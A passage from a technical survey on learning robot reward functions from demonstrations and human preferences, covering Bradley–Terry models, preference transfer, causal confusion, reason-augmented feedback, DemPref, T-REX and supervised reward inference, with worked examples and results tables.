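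Gui and Doshi's experiments with λ show signs of both errors. On the half-cheetah, the target return was 5,835 with λ = 0.1. It fell to 4,541 with λ = 0.05, which discards less, while the source returns barely changed. With λ = 0.5, the target return fell to 4,089 and the source returns fell by more than a tenth. The size of the peak is uncertain because the paper's text reports 4,746 for λ = 0.1, while its tables report 5,835. The lower figure would also reduce TraIRL's lead over I2L on the half-cheetah to about 230.

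Their theory cannot determine how much information the encoder should discard. It defines a reward as transferable if the abstract states that the learner visits in the source have nearly the same distribution as those that an optimal policy visits in the target. An encoder that mapped every state to the same point would satisfy this condition, but its reward would be the same everywhere. In practice, the decoders and the discriminator prevent this collapse, but only for information that matters in the source tasks. If no source table held anything breakable, the discriminator would provide no training signal for preserving the difference between an intact glass and a broken one.

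## Learning a reward from preferences and using it on a new task

A skilled operator's demonstrations rarely show a glass falling off the table, so they contain little evidence of how bad that would be. Preference-based reinforcement learning can get this evidence from comparisons. The robot arm makes its own attempts, some of which go wrong, and a person watches two of them and says which is better. The person does not need to be able to steer the arm.

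Most of the experiments below used simulated manipulation, and in most of them a program made the comparisons using the simulator's true reward. People made the comparisons in some early tests on simulated walking robots and in a recent study with real robot arms.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual model of these judgements is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If R_A and R_B are the returns of two clips under some reward, the probability that a person prefers A is

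P(A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in returns. If clip A has a return of 3 and clip B a return of 2, the person prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same probability. A soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 1 chooses between two routes by the same formula.

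The algorithm fits a reward by minimising the sum of −log P(the answer given) over all the comparisons. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B. Each answer raises the return of the chosen clip and lowers that of the other, with a larger effect when the answer was less expected.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built this into a loop that works with neural networks:

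1. The policy acts in the environment and learns from the current reward.
2. The algorithm picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and a person says which is better or that they are equally good.
3. The algorithm refits the reward to all the answers so far.
4. The policy continues training on the new reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next clips.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks at once and asked people to compare the pairs on which the networks disagreed most. They also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious. In eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human answers per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, which took less than an hour to collect.

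Christiano and colleagues needed to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them all at the start, the learned reward captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, for example, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score. As a policy improves, it reaches states that were not in the early clips, and the reward there is a guess until someone compares clips from those states. Reward transfer lacks this correction because the reward is frozen and nobody compares clips from the target task.

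*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons needed. Before asking for any comparisons, the robot practises reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random movements. Whenever the learned reward changes, the algorithm recalculates the rewards of all stored experience, which lets it use SAC and learn from old runs. On six Meta-World manipulation tasks, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward.

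Both studies trained the policy and the reward together in one environment. Guided cost learning showed that a reward learned alongside a successful policy can still fail to train a new policy from scratch.

### What comparisons can identify

If every clip lasts 50 steps, adding 1 to the reward of every step adds 50 to both returns. The difference between the returns stays the same, so people's preferences can't reveal the constant. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero. They also changed their tasks so that every run had the same length and the constant didn't affect which behavior was best. The constant would matter in a target task that ends on success. Comparing clips of different lengths could reveal it if people judge clips by total reward.

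Comparisons can also expose potential shaping, which demonstrations in a single environment cannot. With no discounting, the shaping terms in a clip add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

Shaping adds the same amount to the returns of two clips that start and end in the same states, but it may add different amounts if the clips end in different states. In the block example, suppose the spot beyond the left end of the wall has a potential of 1 and every other state has a potential of 0. In clip A the arm pushes the block to that spot, and in clip B it pushes the block to the matching spot on the right. Neither clip reaches the mark, so under the true reward each has a return of 0 and people should choose A half the time. Under the shaped reward, A has a return of 1 and people should choose it 73% of the time. A few dozen answers would probably show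 which reward is right.

This assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip. They may also consider how promising the final position looks. If the left route is shorter on the source table, a person may prefer clip A because the block is closer to success. The learned reward will then include a bonus for that spot, which is misleading on a target table where the left route is closed.

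There is some evidence that people judge this way. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the resulting policy did better than one trained on the true reward. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) models preferences with the advantage of each action instead of its reward, citing earlier work that found this closer to human judgement. Such judgements help the robot learn faster in the source task, but they may transfer worse than judgements of reward alone because an advantage depends on where actions lead.

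Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons could determine if the Bradley–Terry model were exactly true. Comparisons of clips of every length, including a single step against no step, determine the reward of every transition possible in the source. Comparisons of complete runs leave potential shaping undetermined if all starting states have the same potential, because the shaping then adds the same amount to every run's total reward.

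In principle, short clips are a better basis for transfer than demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a learning method uses only the expert's policy, and the reward may depend on the next state, the learned reward can be almost anything wherever the dynamics have changed. Comparisons of short clips avoid this problem because they are based on the transitions that occurred. They still provide no evidence about transitions that were impossible in the source. For example, if the experimenter removes the wall, the block can slide across the place where the wall stood, which no source clip shows.

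Noisy answers can be more informative than perfect ones. A person who always picked the clip with the higher return would reveal the order of the returns but not the size of the differences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing one clip 73% of the time indicates a difference of 1, and choosing it 95% of the time indicates a difference of about 3. The arm needs these sizes to decide whether a faster push is worth a small risk of breaking the glass. But the estimates depend on people making mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes. *B-Pref* (2021) points out that Bradley–Terry describes one kind of teacher, and that the inferred preferences can be poor if real teachers are irrational in some other way.

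Limited data leaves much more of the reward undetermined. Taranovic and colleagues emphasise that each answer constrains only the total reward for a clip. Suppose a clip shows the arm reaching for a block, grasping it and lifting it. Rewards of 0, 0 and 3 for these steps fit the answer as well as rewards of 1, 1 and 1, but the two reward functions assign different values to lifting in a target task where the block starts in the gripper. Taranovic and colleagues avoid the problem during policy training by weighting every action in a clip by the score of the whole clip. This helps the robot learn from recorded clips, but it does not determine which step deserved the credit, and a reward for a new environment depends on that information.

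### Choosing questions with the target in mind

Preference-learning methods usually choose the next comparison to maximise *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward's parameters. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that this wastes comparisons when the reward is meant for another setting, because some parameters may not matter there.

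Suppose an operator may or may not mind breakage, and may or may not mind motor noise, with all four combinations equally likely. A question that settles whether breakage matters and one that settles whether noise matters would each reduce the four candidate rewards to two, so their information gain is equal. But if the target arm is silent, only the question about breakage is useful.

The method of Ellis and colleagues starts with a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two candidate rewards, with parameters w and w′, agree in the target. It then gives each possible question Q the score

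Σ_q E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers q and the averages run over candidates drawn from the current beliefs about the reward. The score is the agreement to expect between two candidates drawn at random after the person has answered. In the example, let f be 0 if two candidates agree about breakage and −1 if they don't. After the question about breakage, the remaining candidates always agree, so the score is 0. After the question about noise, two random candidates still disagree about breakage half the time, so the score is −0.5. The algorithm asks about breakage.

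Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f, each of which compares two rewards. The first measures how well each reward predicts the answers implied by the other to questions about target behaviour. The second compares the probabilities that the two rewards give to a set of target trajectories. The third uses EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores potential shaping and differences of scale.

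The researchers tested the three versions in Assistive Gym on a task where a robot arm feeds a patient. They assumed they had a Sawyer arm for collecting preferences but wanted a reward for a Jaco arm. The true reward was the negative distance from the spoon to a position that only the simulated user knew, and about 95% of the user's answers matched it. With the same number of questions, all three versions produced rewards that agreed with the true reward better than information gain did, on all three measures.

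This is good evidence that considering the target when choosing questions helps. It is weaker evidence about transfer between arms, because a reward based on the spoon's position means the same thing for both. The test also compared reward functions, not the success of a Jaco policy trained on them. The method needs sample trajectories from the target and a reward with few enough parameters to maintain a probability distribution over them. Demonstrations could provide the initial distribution.

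### Reusing preferences from another task

Reusing old preferences assumes that people want similar things in different tasks. Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption with real users in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks*, though they learned from demonstrations rather than comparisons. Each participant assembled a small model in six steps, in any order they liked, and later a model airplane in 17 steps. The researchers described each step by features such as whether it used the previous step's tool and whether the hard work came early or late. They used maximum-entropy IRL to learn how much weight each person gave these features in the small task. These weights predicted that person's next actions on the airplane well enough for a robot to anticipate them.

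That approach needs features that mean the same thing in both tasks. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, transfer the preference labels themselves, and need no shared features. They start with labelled trajectories from a source task, such as pressing a button, and unlabelled ones from a target task, such as opening a window:

1. Measure the distance between every two source trajectories and between every two target trajectories.
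2. Match source trajectories to target trajectories so that pairs that are far apart in one task correspond to pairs that are far apart in the other.
3. Give each target pair the label of the source pairs it matches, weighted by the strength of the match.
4. Fit a reward to these labels, and use it to train a policy on recorded target data.

The matching in step 2 is a form of *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for pairing up two distributions at the lowest total cost. It looks for weights T that minimise

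Σ |d_s(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d_t(yⱼ, yⱼ′)|² Tᵢⱼ Tᵢ′ⱼ′,

where d_s and d_t are the distances within the source and within the target, and Tᵢⱼ is how strongly source trajectory xᵢ matches target trajectory yⱼ. The formula never measures a distance from a source trajectory to a target one, so the two tasks can have different state descriptions.

Because the matching uses only distances, it can fail badly when the trajectories are arranged symmetrically. Suppose a bad, a middling and a good attempt lie at 0, 1 and 5 on a line in both tasks. Only one matching preserves the distances, and it pairs good with good. If they lie at 0, 1 and 2, the reversed matching fits equally well and flips every preference label.

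The transferred labels contain many errors, so PEARL also estimates how uncertain each reward is. The network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward at each step, and the loss applies both to the means and to rewards sampled from these distributions. An extra term stops the variance from shrinking to zero. This design is meant to let a wrong label increase the uncertainty instead of pulling the reward sharply in the wrong direction.

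The tests used eight pairs of Meta-World tasks and two pairs from Robomimic, another set of simulated manipulation tasks. The table gives average success rates. In the first row, the labels for the target task came from its true reward.

| Labels and reward model | Meta-World | Robomimic | All ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True target labels, ordinary reward | 91.7% | 52.2% | 83.8% |
| Transferred labels, ordinary reward | 76.5% | 47.4% | 71.2% |
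| Transferred labels, reward with uncertainty (PEARL) | 84.0% | 54.6% | 78.1% |

PEARL came within six points of the result with true labels, even though only 74.9% of the transferred labels were correct. Copying labels from the most similar source trajectories gave 38.1% on Meta-World. Some results varied widely between training runs. When PEARL learned to close a door using labels from button pressing, its success rate was 78.4%, with a standard deviation of 29.5 points.

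PEARL trains a new reward on trajectories from the target task instead of reusing a fixed reward from the source task, so the robot must already have recorded varied attempts at the new task. Liu and colleagues also note that both tasks must have the same action space and that the matching becomes slow with high-dimensional inputs such as images.

### Rewards that predict preferences for the wrong reasons

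A learned reward may predict people's answers from cues unrelated to their reasons, a problem called *causal confusion*. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated arm tasks, using 52,326 comparisons for each. They fitted a reward, checked it on held-out comparisons, trained a policy on it, and measured how often that policy succeeded.

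| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The failures came from the learned reward, not the reinforcement learning algorithm, so further training would only have reinforced the wrong behavior. In all three tasks, the failed policy scored higher under the learned reward than the successful policy, which was trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4.

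In the feeding task, for example, the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front in almost every clip. Suppose a position 10 cm in front of the mouth counts as +10, the mouth as 0, and 10 cm behind it as −10. As long as the spoon stays in front, "a smaller distance is better" and "a smaller number is better" agree on every comparison. The learned reward favored smaller numbers, so the policy trained on it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the arm folded up and spun.

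These failures occurred without any change in the dynamics, the layout or the goal. Training the policy was enough to bring the arm into states where the cue no longer predicted the true reward. A new environment gives the arm more ways to reach such states, so accuracy on comparisons from the source environment is poor evidence that a reward will transfer.

Tien and colleagues tested what makes the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on reaching but not on feeding. In feeding, the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward needs. Noisy preference labels led to much worse policies, even though the learned reward's accuracy on unseen comparisons stayed high. Larger reward networks did not reliably help, and penalising the policy for leaving the training data made performance worse.

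Missing inputs had the largest effect. When the learned reward's inputs left out the food on the spoon, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the arm brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward, also without this input, succeeded 99% of the time. The arm therefore needed this information only to learn the right reward.

A related failure can happen even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end during training. Agents could learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

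### Asking people for their reasons

A comparison provides at most one bit of information, which is rarely enough to distinguish the cause of a preference from a feature that happens to accompany it. If the preferred clip always shows the arm picking up a large red box and the other clip always shows it picking up a small blue one, the answers cannot reveal whether size or colour matters. The person could resolve this by giving a reason, such as "because it is larger".

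Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, introduced ReCouPLe, a method that uses such reasons. A frozen language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable network turns each clip into a vector φ, and the clip's reward is the inner product φ · θ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

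φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

The reward splits in the same way, into φ∥ · θ and φ⊥ · θ. The training loss has three terms:

- a Bradley–Terry loss that uses only the part along the reason, so that this part has to explain the preference;
- a penalty on differences between the two clips in the remaining part;
- a limit on the share of the total reward that can come from the part along the reason, so that the rest does not vanish.

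Suppose the vectors have two components, size and colour, with ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.6, 0.8). The clip with the large red box has φ = (1, 1) and the clip with the small blue box has φ = (0, 0). Their rewards are 1.4 and 0, so the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts the preference well. But if the colours are swapped, the large blue box scores 0.6 and the small red one 0.8, so the model wrongly predicts a preference for the small box. In ReCouPLe, only the 0.6 for size helps explain the preference, and the difference of 0.8 for colour incurs a penalty of 0.8² = 0.64. The network reduces this penalty by giving both boxes the same value for colour.

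Hwang and colleagues tested this in the ManiSkill simulator. The arm had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the researchers swapped the colours for the test. The table gives the average share of test comparisons that each reward predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

| Input and number of training tasks | Comparisons only | ReCouPLe |
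|---|---|---|
| Simulator state, two tasks | 71% | 88% |
| Simulator state, four tasks | 86% | 88% |
| Images, two tasks | 42% | 85% |
| Images, four tasks | 71% | 99% |

Reasons helped most when the reward took images as input and there were few tasks. With images and two tasks, the ordinary reward did worse than guessing, as one would expect if it relied on colour. It did almost as well as ReCouPLe with simulator state and four tasks, so more varied tasks can partly replace reasons.

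People would need to explain only some of their answers. Accuracy on the picking task after the swap was 78% with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, and 82% with reasons for all of them. Varying the wording of the reasons raised accuracy slightly, to 87%.

In the second experiment, Hwang and colleagues tested transfer to a new task. They trained a reward on three Meta-World tasks: Push, Push-Wall, in which the arm pushes an object past a wall, and Pick-Place-Wall, in which it lifts an object over one. Each task had 2,000 comparisons with reasons, such as keeping a firm grasp. The unseen task was Pick-Place, which has no wall. A reward that has learned about grasping separately from avoiding walls should be able to score Pick-Place without new comparisons.

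On Pick-Place, the ordinary reward predicted 54.7% of comparisons correctly, little better than guessing. ReCouPLe reached 66.3%, and a less strict version, which lets the remaining part differ between clips as long as the part along the reason differs more, reached 62.7%. Policies trained on recorded Pick-Place data did better with either ReCouPLe reward than with the ordinary one.

An accuracy of 66% is still low, though part of the difficulty lies in the training tasks, since ReCouPLe reached only 65% on Pick-Place-Wall, which it had trained on. The results suggest that reasons help a reward transfer to a related task, but the reward is far from reliable. All the preferences and reasons came from programs, which can identify the reward component that made the difference. People may give reasons that are incomplete or not what actually decided their preference.

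### Letting people name what they are judging

Some comparisons have no clear answer, as when one arm plates toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic, and another uses the spatula but drops the toast. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people compare two attempts separately on any qualities they name, such as speed, hygiene or careful placement. It keeps a separate score for each quality, whereas ReCouPLe uses a reason to improve one overall score.

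The reward model takes a video and the name of a quality and outputs a score for that quality. It is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, summed over every quality the person judged. Because the names are ordinary text, the model can treat "speed" and "fast" as similar without a fixed list. The policy then learns by imitation from all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores as extra inputs. To get a fast and careful attempt, the user asks for high scores on both qualities.

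For the toast task, people judged 295 pairs of attempts and gave 1,477 answers covering 41 named qualities. Each answer took about half as long to collect as an ordinary overall preference, because people gave several answers each time they watched a pair of videos.

Torne and colleagues tested the method on a real Franka arm that put a cube in a bowl, folded shorts, plated toast and set a table. Its average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. In a simulated test of placing objects in containers, it reached 84%, against 79% for ordinary preferences, a difference within the margin of error.

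In another simulated task, more relevant to transfer, an arm had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations included slow attempts for both pegs but fast ones only for the left. The trained policy placed the nut on the right peg faster than any demonstration had, so it combined the speed of one group of attempts with the location of another. Without retraining, the same policy could also place the nut on the left peg. Separating qualities in this way could be useful when a new job needs a different balance of them, such as more care and less speed.

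The user has to choose scores that the policy can achieve, and the policy accepts only the qualities chosen before it was trained. Torne and colleagues also did not freeze the reward and train a new policy in a changed environment. In the closest comparison, they averaged the same reward model's scores into one number and used it to weight the training data for another policy. That policy succeeded only 18% of the time at placing objects in containers. Much of the method's success therefore seems to depend on giving the policy the separate scores, so a reward intended for reuse would have to work without them or be transferred together with them.

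## Combining demonstrations with preferences

Demonstrations and preferences tend to fail in different ways. A single recording of an operator pushing a block around a wall to a mark shows where the block should end up, which way round the wall it can go, and roughly how fast it should move. But an operator who drives a seven-joint arm from a keyboard can't control all the joints at once, so the recording also contains unintended detours and near misses. Demonstrations can also include habits that people don't want a robot to copy. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that people want a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do.

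Comparisons avoid these problems, but each answer carries so little information that a robot starting from nothing needs many of them just to learn that the block belongs on the mark. A natural plan is to use demonstrations to find roughly the right reward, then use comparisons to learn the trade-offs that people demonstrate badly, such as the one between speed and distance from a glass.

### DemPref

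Palan and colleagues turned this plan into a method called DemPref. It assumes that the reward of a run is w · Φ, where Φ lists known features of the run and w lists their unknown weights. The method keeps a probability for every possible w:

1. The operator records one or more demonstrations.
2. The algorithm converts them into a starting belief, P(w) ∝ exp(β Σ w · Φ), where the sum runs over the demonstrations. The *rationality coefficient* β is the inverse of the expert's temperature, so a high β means that the algorithm trusts the demonstrations.
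3. It generates two new motions to show alongside a demonstration. It chooses them so that even the least informative answer would rule out as much of the remaining probability as possible.
4. The person ranks all three.
5. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each w by the probability that a person with those weights would give this ranking. The top-ranked motion replaces the demonstration in the next question.
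6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the belief settles.

Keeping the demonstration among the options helps because searching for informative motions is hard for an arm with many joints. The search can return two terrible motions, and a person's choice between them reveals little.

Suppose the features are speed and clearance from a glass, in arbitrary units. The operator's demonstration is fast but passes close to the glass, so Φ = (3, 1). Three candidates for w are initially equally likely, and β = 1. The demonstration's returns under them are 3, 3 and 1, so the candidates' probabilities become proportional to e³, e³ and e¹. For simplicity, suppose the algorithm then shows the person only one new motion, which is slower but stays farther from the glass, with Φ = (2, 3). The person prefers it to the demonstration.

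| Candidate weights (speed, clearance) | Probability after the demonstration | Chance of preferring the wide motion | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): only speed matters | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| (0.8, 0.6): both matter | 47% | 60% | 61% |
| (0, 1): only clearance matters | 6% | 88% | 12% |

The third column comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The last column is the product of the second and third columns, rescaled to add up to 100%. The demonstration made the third candidate unlikely but could not separate the first two, and the answer separated them.

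The formula in step 2 wrongly leaves out Z(w), the sum over all possible runs in maximum-entropy IRL. A feature that is high in every possible run therefore gets a high weight, even though the operator did nothing to cause it.

### Results in simulation and with people

Palan and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the direction of the true ones in three simulated tasks: driving, landing a lunar lander, and moving a Fetch arm to a goal while keeping its hand low and away from a box. With one demonstration, ten questions were enough to reach an accuracy that took 30 questions without it in the driving task, 35 with the lander and 20 with the arm.

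With the Fetch arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Palan and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of demonstrations on that task. Keeping the demonstration as an option in the preference questions helped most when the demonstration was poor.

Directional accuracy is an imperfect substitute for regret. In the example above, the weights (0.9, 0.44) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match, but the fast motion scores higher under the first pair and the wide motion scores higher under the second.

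The user study came closer to testing transfer. Fifteen people taught a real Fetch arm the same reaching task twice, once using Bayesian IRL with five demonstrations and once using DemPref with one demonstration and 15 questions. This was a simpler version of DemPref that left the demonstration out of the questions. Palan and colleagues then moved the objects, trained new policies on the learned rewards in simulation, and showed each participant the results on the real arm. Participants thought the arm did the task better with DemPref and preferred DemPref for future use (p = 0.02 for both).

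The IRL rewards often failed badly. Several gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, and in a test layout where the obstacle stood closer to the arm, the arm did not try to reach the goal. If the IRL system also left out the sum over possible runs, that may have contributed, since every run has a high clearance when the obstacle is out of the way. Palan and colleagues expect better features and more varied training layouts would have helped IRL. Participants did not find DemPref easier to use, partly because each question took about 45 seconds to generate.

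### Which questions to ask, and when to stop

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, found a fault in the way DemPref chose its questions. Its rule favours questions whose answer the robot can't predict, and by that standard a choice between two *identical* motions is ideal. They replaced the rule with information gain, which they write as

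(the robot's uncertainty about the answer) − (the person's own uncertainty when answering).

A question that compares two identical motions now scores zero, because the person could only guess at the answer. In user studies with two simulated tasks and a real Fetch arm, people found the new questions easier to answer.

Information gain also gives a stopping rule. Each question carries a penalty, such as for the person's time, measured in the same units as the information. The robot stops asking when even the best question has a penalty larger than its expected information gain. The question in the worked example has an expected gain of about 0.11 bits, so the robot should ask it only if the penalty is lower than that.

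Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it arrives, but a robot that has already seen one can ask better questions. Their proof works for a single question. For a series, it assumes that greedily picking the best next question also produces the best series, which they acknowledge elsewhere is not guaranteed. In simulation, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

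Bıyık and colleagues do not determine the best number of demonstrations, but in practice they recommend starting with one.

In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) value a question by how much its answer would improve the robot's expected return from its current state. The robot asks questions during deployment, which suits a setting that has changed, but it uses no demonstrations and must learn a family of possible tasks in advance.

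### Learning from ranked demonstrations

If the operator has already recorded several attempts of varying quality, ranking them provides preferences without any new motions. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses such rankings in a method called T-REX. T-REX trains a neural network to give higher-ranked attempts a higher total reward by applying the Bradley–Terry loss to short pieces of the attempts.

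Ordinary IRL finds a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so the resulting policy tends to be about as good as the demonstrator. T-REX only needs a reward that scores better attempts above worse ones. Suppose three attempts to push a block leave it 30, 20 and 10 cm short of the mark. A reward that increases as the distance shrinks fits this ranking, and a policy trained on it can push the block all the way to the mark, which no demonstration did.

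Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated walking robots and Atari video games. Its policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration. For the walking robots, the demonstrations came from early stages of a policy's training, and the simulator's true reward determined their ranking. The new policy's reward also included a standard penalty for effort, so it was not entirely learned.

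Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced D-REX, which doesn't need a person to rank anything, in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. D-REX clones the demonstrator's behaviour, runs the cloned policy with increasing amounts of random noise, and assumes that noisier runs are worse. T-REX then learns from this ranking. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX also produced policies that significantly outperformed the demonstrator.

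A theorem in the same paper gives a condition under which the new policy is certain to beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than

δ + 2e/(1 − γ),

where e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and δ measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from optimal. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the second term is 0.2. The guarantee is therefore easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor, and says nothing about improving on an expert who is already close to optimal.

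The ranking assumption can fail. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains. There are plausible examples in manipulation. Random shaking may free a jammed peg, so a noisy run succeeds where the cloned policy fails. If the operator always stops the block short of the mark, some noise may push it closer. If the slightest disturbance makes the gripper drop an object, all noise levels look equally bad and the ranking contains little information.

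T-REX has a milder version of the problem because it labels short pieces of each attempt by the rank of the whole attempt. The start of a good attempt, before the arm has touched the block, can be labeled better than the end of a mediocre one, when the block has nearly reached its target. T-REX partly relies on these errors averaging out over many pieces.

Brown and colleagues suggest that adding noise is an easy substitute for demonstrations under different dynamics, which would be useful for transfer. The two are only loosely comparable, because an operator on a slicker table adjusts the push in a way that shows what the operator wants, and random noise doesn't provide that information.

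### Feedback as a noisy choice

DemPref can combine rankings with demonstrations because it treats both as choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to many kinds of feedback. A person chooses an option c from a set C, and each option corresponds to some robot behaviour ψ(c). The probability of the choice is

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))),

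where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. For a comparison, C contains two clips. For a demonstration, it contains every motion the person could have shown. When someone switches the arm off, the options are to let it continue or to make it stay where it is. A reward formula written by a designer is also a choice, from all the formulas the designer might have written.

If the choices are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, so a learner can combine any mixture of feedback. Jeon and colleagues tested this in gridworlds, using an algorithm to pick the type of feedback that would narrow down the reward most. It chose demonstrations early and comparisons later, in line with DemPref. On held-out maps, the mixture gave lower regret than demonstrations alone and needed fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

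The result depends on β, which the designer usually has to guess. In the worked example, lowering the demonstration's β from 1 to 0.02 makes the algorithm almost ignore the demonstration. The person's same answer then leaves probabilities of 16%, 35% and 49%, and the most likely candidate is now the one for which speed doesn't matter. If β is too high, the algorithm instead treats the operator's clumsiness as intention. Multiplying the likelihoods makes this worse when the demonstrations share a flaw, because five recordings with the same habit count as five independent pieces of evidence.

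Assuming the wrong set of options can mislead the learner just as much. Suppose the keyboard moves the arm's hand along only one axis at a time, so the operator has to steer the block around the glass in right-angled turns. A learner that assumes the operator could have chosen a smooth curve will infer that the operator prefers right-angled turns.

Jeon and colleagues studied the case where a person can choose which type of feedback to give. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path, this suggests that no available correction was good enough. In a gridworld with lava, learners that used this information had lower regret. But when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random, learners designed for deliberate choices ended up with badly wrong beliefs and high regret. If the choice was at least moderately deliberate, misjudging how deliberate it was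 changed the learner's beliefs very little.

### Learning how people err from examples

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider et al., 2025) reviews results suggesting that better guesses about β won't be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed that behaviour alone generally cannot reveal both a person's reward and how the person departs from it. Hong et al. (2023) showed that when actions are continuous, as they are for a robot arm, very small errors in the model of human behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

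Supervised Reward Inference (SRI) learns how behaviour relates to reward from data, instead of assuming a model of human error. It needs training tasks with known rewards, and examples of how people behave when they want each task done. One network compresses the behaviour into a vector that describes the task. Another predicts a state's reward from the state and this vector. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions. For a new task, SRI predicts the reward from behaviour alone. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, it converges to the average of the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by how likely each one is.

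Schwarzer and colleagues tested SRI in the Meta-World simulator, where an arm had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it there. The main experiments used 1,280 training tasks, each with 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. Programs generated several kinds of flawed behaviour:

- *Noisy*: the hand moves towards the goal but often heads for a random place instead.
- *Offset*: the hand moves to the wrong place, at a position that depends systematically on the goal.
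- *Circling*: the hand circles a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal.
- *Gesture*: in the pick-and-place task, the hand moves towards the goal without touching the object.

The table shows how close the hand or object was to the goal, averaged over the run. The starting distance counts as 0 and the goal as 1, and a negative score means it moved away from the goal.

| Task and behaviour | SRI reward | True reward | Best of behaviour cloning, GAIL and AIRL |
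|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, circling | 0.93 | 0.96 | −0.93 |
| Pick and place, circling | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Pick and place, gesture | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

SRI also did well on the reaching task with a single noisy demonstration. With offset behaviour, it was nearly optimal whenever different goals led to different motions, because it could learn to reverse the offset.

The imitation methods could not succeed here, because they assume that the demonstrator is trying to do the task and they received no data from other tasks. The inference problem was also narrow, since only the position of the goal varied within each task family and the gesture had to convey just three coordinates. SRI had already learned the value of grasping from the labelled rewards.

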